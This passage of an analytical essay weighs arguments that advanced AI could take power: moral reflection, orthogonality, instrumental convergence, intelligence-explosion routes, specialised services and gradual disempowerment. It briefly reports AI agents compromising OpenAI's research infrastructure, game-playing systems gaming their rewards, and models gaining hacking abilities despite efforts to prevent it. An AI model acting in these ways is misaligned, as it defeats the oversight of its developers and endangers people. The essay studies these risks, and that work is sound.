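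In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only psychologically normal people, or that other motives can defeat the moral one.

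If the Tall Order might be true, the estimated risk is lower but not zero. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. If we think the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true, the overall risk is 7%.

Even a risk estimate of zero is too optimistic, because a moral system might not spare us. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom has considered a compromise in which it would leave the Milky Way to us and convert the rest of the universe. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be best, though they don't think we should call that a "risk".

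Without objective moral truths, we know even less about where reflection would lead. Müller and Cannon said in the discussion that they assume the results of reflection wouldn't be random. A reader answered that AI systems might predictably conclude that people were evil for having enslaved them. In Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an AI system with general intelligence would be free to reject the values it was given. If so, reflection could lead a system to reject good goals as well as bad ones.

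Reflection might also come too late. One reader imagined a system that destroys all life, spends 30 million years on Go, and only then realises that Go doesn't matter.

### Do some abilities require particular goals?

Dung thinks that critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that a system can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. Current training methods suggest that abilities don't depend on goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward almost anything, and the system gets better at earning the reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned more points than playing properly. But Dung leaves open whether developers could teach a system to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks no matter what they rewarded.

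The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world might depend on each other, citing evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that scenarios such as the paperclip maker are unrealistic because evolved intelligence is never separate from values. What an animal learns, it argues, depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but their values need not include concern for other creatures, since a leopard's needs teach it to hunt antelopes.

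Other critics accept that a strange goal is possible but argue that it is unlikely to last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 online essay, argues that competition favours agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open. The essay acknowledges that this does not guarantee that such agents would be compatible with people. Intelligence would make us safe only if it ruled out the harmful goals in particular.

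### The version that survives

The argument no longer equivocates if we put it like this:

1. Companies may build an AI system that is better than people in enough fields to escape their control, partly because it can find means they haven't thought of.
2. There is a substantial chance that training will give the system a harmful final goal.
3. The system may not replace this goal with a harmless one before it acts on it.
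4. Pursuing the goal may lead the system to take power at people's expense.

The word "may" makes the first premise weaker than Müller and Cannon's version, in which superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control. A reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it could be out of control, and Müller and Cannon agreed that this might change the structure of the argument.

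The second premise is stronger than the orthogonality thesis, according to which harmful goals are merely possible. A taxi driver could want nothing more than to crash, but we take taxis because hardly any drivers do. Anyone arguing that AI is dangerous has to explain why harmful goals are likely, for example because developers can't reliably control which goals a system learns. Dung calls the claim that such control is very difficult a strong assumption.

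The fourth premise relies on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as staying in existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a satisfactory general formal argument that power is one of these means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support the argument for catastrophe. Even if power would be useful to an agent whatever its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent would do serious harm to get it.

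## Could AI become powerful in many fields without general intelligence?

The argument that survives Müller and Cannon's objection requires an AI system that is better than people in enough fields to escape their control. The number of fields needed depends on how AI would gain power. A system that is good only at AI research might build others that are good at everything else, or thousands of narrow systems might together run an economy that none of them understands. Some ways of gaining power require abilities that improve together, some require a general learner, and some require neither.

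### An explosion in one ability

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion began with a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) showed that an explosion could start from much less. He first restated Good's argument with three levels: AI as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The step from the second level to the third relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

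Much depends on this thesis. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if returns diminish, so that each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), even an endless series of successors would end up only about 21% more intelligent than the original.

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow by 10%, so Chalmers rebuilt the argument without that assumption. The new version needs two abilities, G and H. People can build a system with more G than they have, and each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more. H is an ability we care about, such as doing science or waging war. G will grow explosively, and if H rises with G, so will H. Chalmers suggests programming as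 a candidate for G, because good programmers can write programs that program.

H can rise much more slowly than G, because Chalmers requires only that enough G will produce any given level of H. Suppose every tenfold increase in a system's programming score adds one point to its persuasion score, so that programming scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 go with persuasion scores of 1, 2 and 3. An explosion in programming skill would then keep making the system more persuasive, though a real explosion would have to stop somewhere. If persuasion could never rise above 2, more programming skill would not make the system any more persuasive once it reached that score.

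An AI system doesn't need to be competent in a field itself if it can build another system that is. The engineers behind Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, didn't have to be Diplomacy champions to build it. In this case the breadth belongs to the laboratory, which must be able to produce competence in whatever field it turns to. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" would then describe a research process rather than a single mind.

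Chalmers also points out that the correlation only has to hold within one type of system. It doesn't matter that Deep Blue and AlphaFold have nothing in common if the abilities of language models rise together.

He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the AI systems themselves, would choose not to continue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some idea of what that choice might look like. In July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it allowed work on its Astra model only in more secure environments. The computing power used by Astra-class models in these experiments fell by 59% within a week. Increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the fall, so a company can evidently stop work on one model without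 slowing down much.

### Is there a single lever?

In 2011 Robin Hanson parodied the intelligence explosion with a "betterness explosion". In the parody, billions of people try to make things slightly better, and perhaps their progress is slow because nobody has found a general theory of betterness. Whoever found one could improve anything, including their own ability to improve things, and would soon take over the world. Such a theory is implausible because a better cup of tea and a better bridge have almost nothing in common except that people prefer them. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is also a name for many separate things that help with different tasks. He wanted clearer signs that a single theory of intelligence existed before he took the fear of it seriously.

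The comparison is a little unfair, because planning, calculating and following a conversation have more in common than tea and bridges do. Developers of language models also seem to have found a general method of improvement, since adding parameters, data and computing power has raised scores on nearly every test at once. But even a modest cut in a model's prediction error takes many times as much computing power. And if Epoch AI's "contingent" world is the right description, much of the broad improvement comes from separate work on each field.

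Chalmers's version partly avoids Hanson's objection because it requires only one self-improving ability. Hanson's doubt then applies to the link between that ability and the others.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's more detailed case against a "local" explosion. In this scenario, a small team with few resources finds a big innovation in AI system design. Within days or months, its system becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, and it takes over. Hanson thought this sounded like a comic-book villain's plot. He argued that in 60 years of research, the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance. He compared brains to cities, which depend more on a mass of useful detail than on a master plan. Each mental task also seems to use many distinct modules, which would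 explain why people's scores on different tests correlate even though there is no single thing to improve. This is close to Godfrey Thomson's explanation of the g factor.

J. Storrs Hall, commenting on the passage, described a slower feedback loop that doesn't require a secret discovery. Once AI started to work, it would attract money and talent, and the results would attract more, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France. This describes the AI industry of the 2020s much better than the scenario of the villain's laboratory does.

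### How fast could it go?

An ability that improves itself may still improve slowly. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

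Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much each one helps to find the next. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before but makes AI researchers one and a half times as productive, the next takes a third longer, and progress slows down. If it makes them three times as productive, the next takes a third less time. In that case, if the first improvement takes a year, the second takes eight months and the third a little over five, and an unlimited number would fit within three years. Limited energy or chips, or slow experiments, would hold the process back long before that, but AI might improve a great deal first.

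Thorstad also questions what is supposed to grow. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement, so doubling a system's hardware doesn't double its skill. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as its logarithm. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, has no natural zero, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% more intelligent than one that scores 150.

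### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of a company's AI research that is done by AI, and includes figures for Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026, sorted them into groups and graded each group on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. It did none of the work with full autonomy. Claude also did the grading, so the figure is less reliable than an outsider's would be.

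OpenAI reported in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. But over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

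The agents' performance varied greatly across different kinds of research work, but it also improved over time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. In a hypothetical choice, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents.

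None of these figures measures whether the resulting models improve faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

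*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Thorstad's expectation, though doubling the pace for a year is far from making AI orders of magnitude more intelligent. Hanson's doubts about a local explosion have held up better so far. Anthropic used thousands of staff and enormous computing power, but its best public model was still roughly level with OpenAI's in November.

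The figures also show that AI research is a much broader skill than chess. OpenAI's analysis divides it into six parts: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If these took equal time and AI did five of them instantly, research could go at most six times faster, because the remaining part would take as long as before. If a system wrote perfect code but couldn't judge which experiment was worth running, people would soon become the bottleneck. High-level planning still made up a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of this kind of judgement, in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

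### From AI research to other fields

If a company trained its models only to do AI research, they would become good diplomats only if their research skills transferred to diplomacy, and there is little evidence of transfer between such distant fields, in AI systems or in people. But companies don't train their models only for AI research. They can apply their faster research to any field that customers will pay for and train the next model on that field as well.

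How well this works depends on how easily developers can check answers in the new field. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's estimate concerned "well specified tasks", and Lorica cautions that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. An AI agent can write thousands of programming problems in an afternoon, along with programs that mark the answers, but developers would have to wait 20 years to find out whether a peace treaty lasts that long. A simulated negotiation would give quicker feedback, but a model would learn the wrong lessons if the simulated diplomats didn't behave like real ones.

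An explosion in AI research would probably improve AI's abilities unevenly. Mathematics, programming and hacking would improve first, because a proof or an attack either works or doesn't, and political skill would lag behind. The lag may not protect people much, since hacking is already one of the more dangerous abilities.

### Using one superpower to get the others

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six tasks that would be especially useful for gaining power. He says a system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding superpower.

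| Superpower | What a system could get with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improved versions of itself |
| Strategising | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Help from people and governments |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys influence and equipment |

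A superintelligence would have all six, but Bostrom argues that a system could start with fewer. A system capable of intelligence amplification could improve itself until it had the rest, and one skilled at strategy might reach the same result more slowly.

A system can acquire a superpower by learning it or by getting someone else to use it for the system. Learning requires general intelligence, or at least the ability to learn five very different skills, while paying for help requires much less. A hacking system that stole a billion dollars could hire lobbyists, much as Stalin obtained an atomic bomb without understanding physics. The system would need only enough judgement to recognise that lobbyists would help and to tell good ones from bad.

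Even that small amount of judgement requires competence well outside the system's speciality. A system that was brilliant at hacking but didn't understand people might empty a bank's accounts without foreseeing that the bank would freeze the transfers and the police would look for the computer. Like Deep Blue, which could only play chess, it would excel at one task but be unable to respond when its opponents did something else.

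Bostrom doubted that anybody could build a machine with even one superpower without solving most of the problems of general AI. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that was superb only at designing molecules but might produce a technology so powerful that no other skill was necessary.

Events in 2026 partly fit his guess. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyberattack abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. People still made the strategic decisions about OpenAI's research at the time, so AI seems to be getting good at hacking before it gets good at strategy. But Astra is a broad language model rather than a specialised hacking system, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became good at hacking even though Moonshot had tried to prevent it.

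### Many specialised services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which companies build many AI services, each with a limited task, instead of a single all-round system. One service translates documents, another designs engines, and another searches for drugs. Together they cover every field.

Some of these services develop new services. Suppose a port wants software to plan how it loads ships. One service collects records of past loadings, another trains a model on them, and a third tests the result. None of them has to understand shipping in general. Drexler argued that AI research could speed up enormously in this way, without any system rewriting itself or any agent pursuing its own goals across many fields. This is Chalmers's argument with the abilities spread over separate programs. The process as a whole can learn almost anything, even if every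 service in it is narrow.

Drexler thought that such services would be easier to control than one superintelligent agent, though he recognised that people could misuse them or build dangerous agents anyway. Critics replied that agents would outcompete the services commercially. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that a system that can choose its own actions and gather its own data will do better than a tool that waits for instructions. The services also need coordination. During an epidemic, a government might have excellent services for vaccine design, hospital logistics and public information, but deciding whether to close the schools requires weighing all three against one another. People would become the bottleneck if they did this themselves, and handing it over would require a system with broader competence.

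Chalmers considered a related proposal, AI that answers questions or does specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step but would probably be unstable, because somebody would eventually build systems without these limits.

So far, developers have mostly preferred general models. Moonshot trained a single model in hundreds of domains instead of building a separate model for each. But Drexler's picture has also come partly true, because general models now delegate work. OpenAI's agents start other agents for parts of a task, and some other agents use specialised programs such as weather models. For judging risk, the breadth of the whole system matters more than that of any one part.

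### Competition between automated firms

Dwarkesh Patel expected automated firms to outcompete people through ordinary commerce, and others have described how this could go wrong without any system trying to seize power. In a 2021 story, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies handing over more and more of their management to AI because it is cheaper and faster. Firms that keep human managers lose customers. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer follow what the economy is producing or stop it from using up resources they need to live.

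In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued more generally that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles, they would need people less, even if elections continued. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens because they can manage without citizens' taxes, and the same might be true of governments funded by taxes on automated firms.

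None of these firms needs a system with general intelligence. One program could do the accounts, another could run the warehouse, and a third could negotiate with suppliers. But AI as a whole has to cover nearly all of the work. If a country had automated everything except repairs to its power stations, a few thousand electricians could halt the economy, which would give them a great deal of bargaining power. People lose this kind of influence only when they have no essential work left to withhold. This route therefore needs AI that can do work across the economy, though developers could automate one job at a time.

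People might also keep control by other means. They own the firms, write the laws and can tax the profits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to consist of supervising AI. It is hard to say whether that supervision would give people real control, since a director who approves a thousand automated decisions a day probably controls few of them.

### More powerful successors of any kind

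Hanson has also argued that the worry has little to do with intelligence. He was replying to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who feared machines that outdo people at manufacturing, discovery, charm and strategy and don't value what people value. The online post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints his reply. Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in their warning and observed that it still made sense. He argued that humanity's capacity has grown faster and faster and its values have changed faster too, so people share more of their lives with younger generations who are more powerful than they are and want different things. In his view, it makes little difference whether these successors are machines, or whether their advantage comes from intelligence or physical power.

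History offers some support for the idea that technology can bring power without greater intelligence. In the First Opium War, which began in 1839, British steamships easily defeated Chinese war junks. The British crews had better engines and guns, and they didn't need to be cleverer than their opponents.

Hanson was also suspicious of the proposal to slow down progress until people can fix the values of their successors. He compared its supporters to totalitarians who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. He doubted that the plan would work and disliked the concentration of power it would require, though he accepted that it belonged among the options.

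The post's writer answered that calling a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our "child" wouldn't be a reason to treat it like one. Somebody has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter. A reader added that human generations disagree about relatively small things. Children rarely have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their parents, while an AI system might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers.

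These replies dispute only how different the values would be, not the claim that greater capacity, whatever its source, is dangerous when combined with sufficiently different values. Intelligence still matters for predicting whether and how soon machines will gain such capacity. A steamship gives its owners an advantage at sea until others build steamships too, but a system that keeps learning could find a new advantage each time people caught up.

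### What each route requires

The table separates what a single AI system would need from what a whole laboratory or economy would need. "None" means the route requires no correlation, transfer or general learning within any one system.

| Route to power in many fields | What it requires | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI research improves itself, and other abilities rise in the same systems | Correlation | Hanson: there may be no single lever |
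| Training only in AI research also makes models good at other things | Transfer | Transfer between distant fields is weak |
| Faster AI research lets laboratories build systems for every field | General learning by the laboratory as a whole | Thorstad: improvements get harder to find |
| A system uses one superpower to learn the others | General learning by that system | A system that can do this is hardly narrow |
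| A system uses one superpower to buy or steal the help it needs | None, apart from some judgement about people | Its victims can respond outside its speciality |
| Specialised services cover all fields together | None, but the process that creates them must be a general learner | Somebody has to coordinate them, and general agents may do better |
| Automated firms outcompete people | None, but AI must do nearly all the work between them | Owners, voters and laws may keep control |
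| Successors have more capacity and different values | None | Different values need not be hostile ones |
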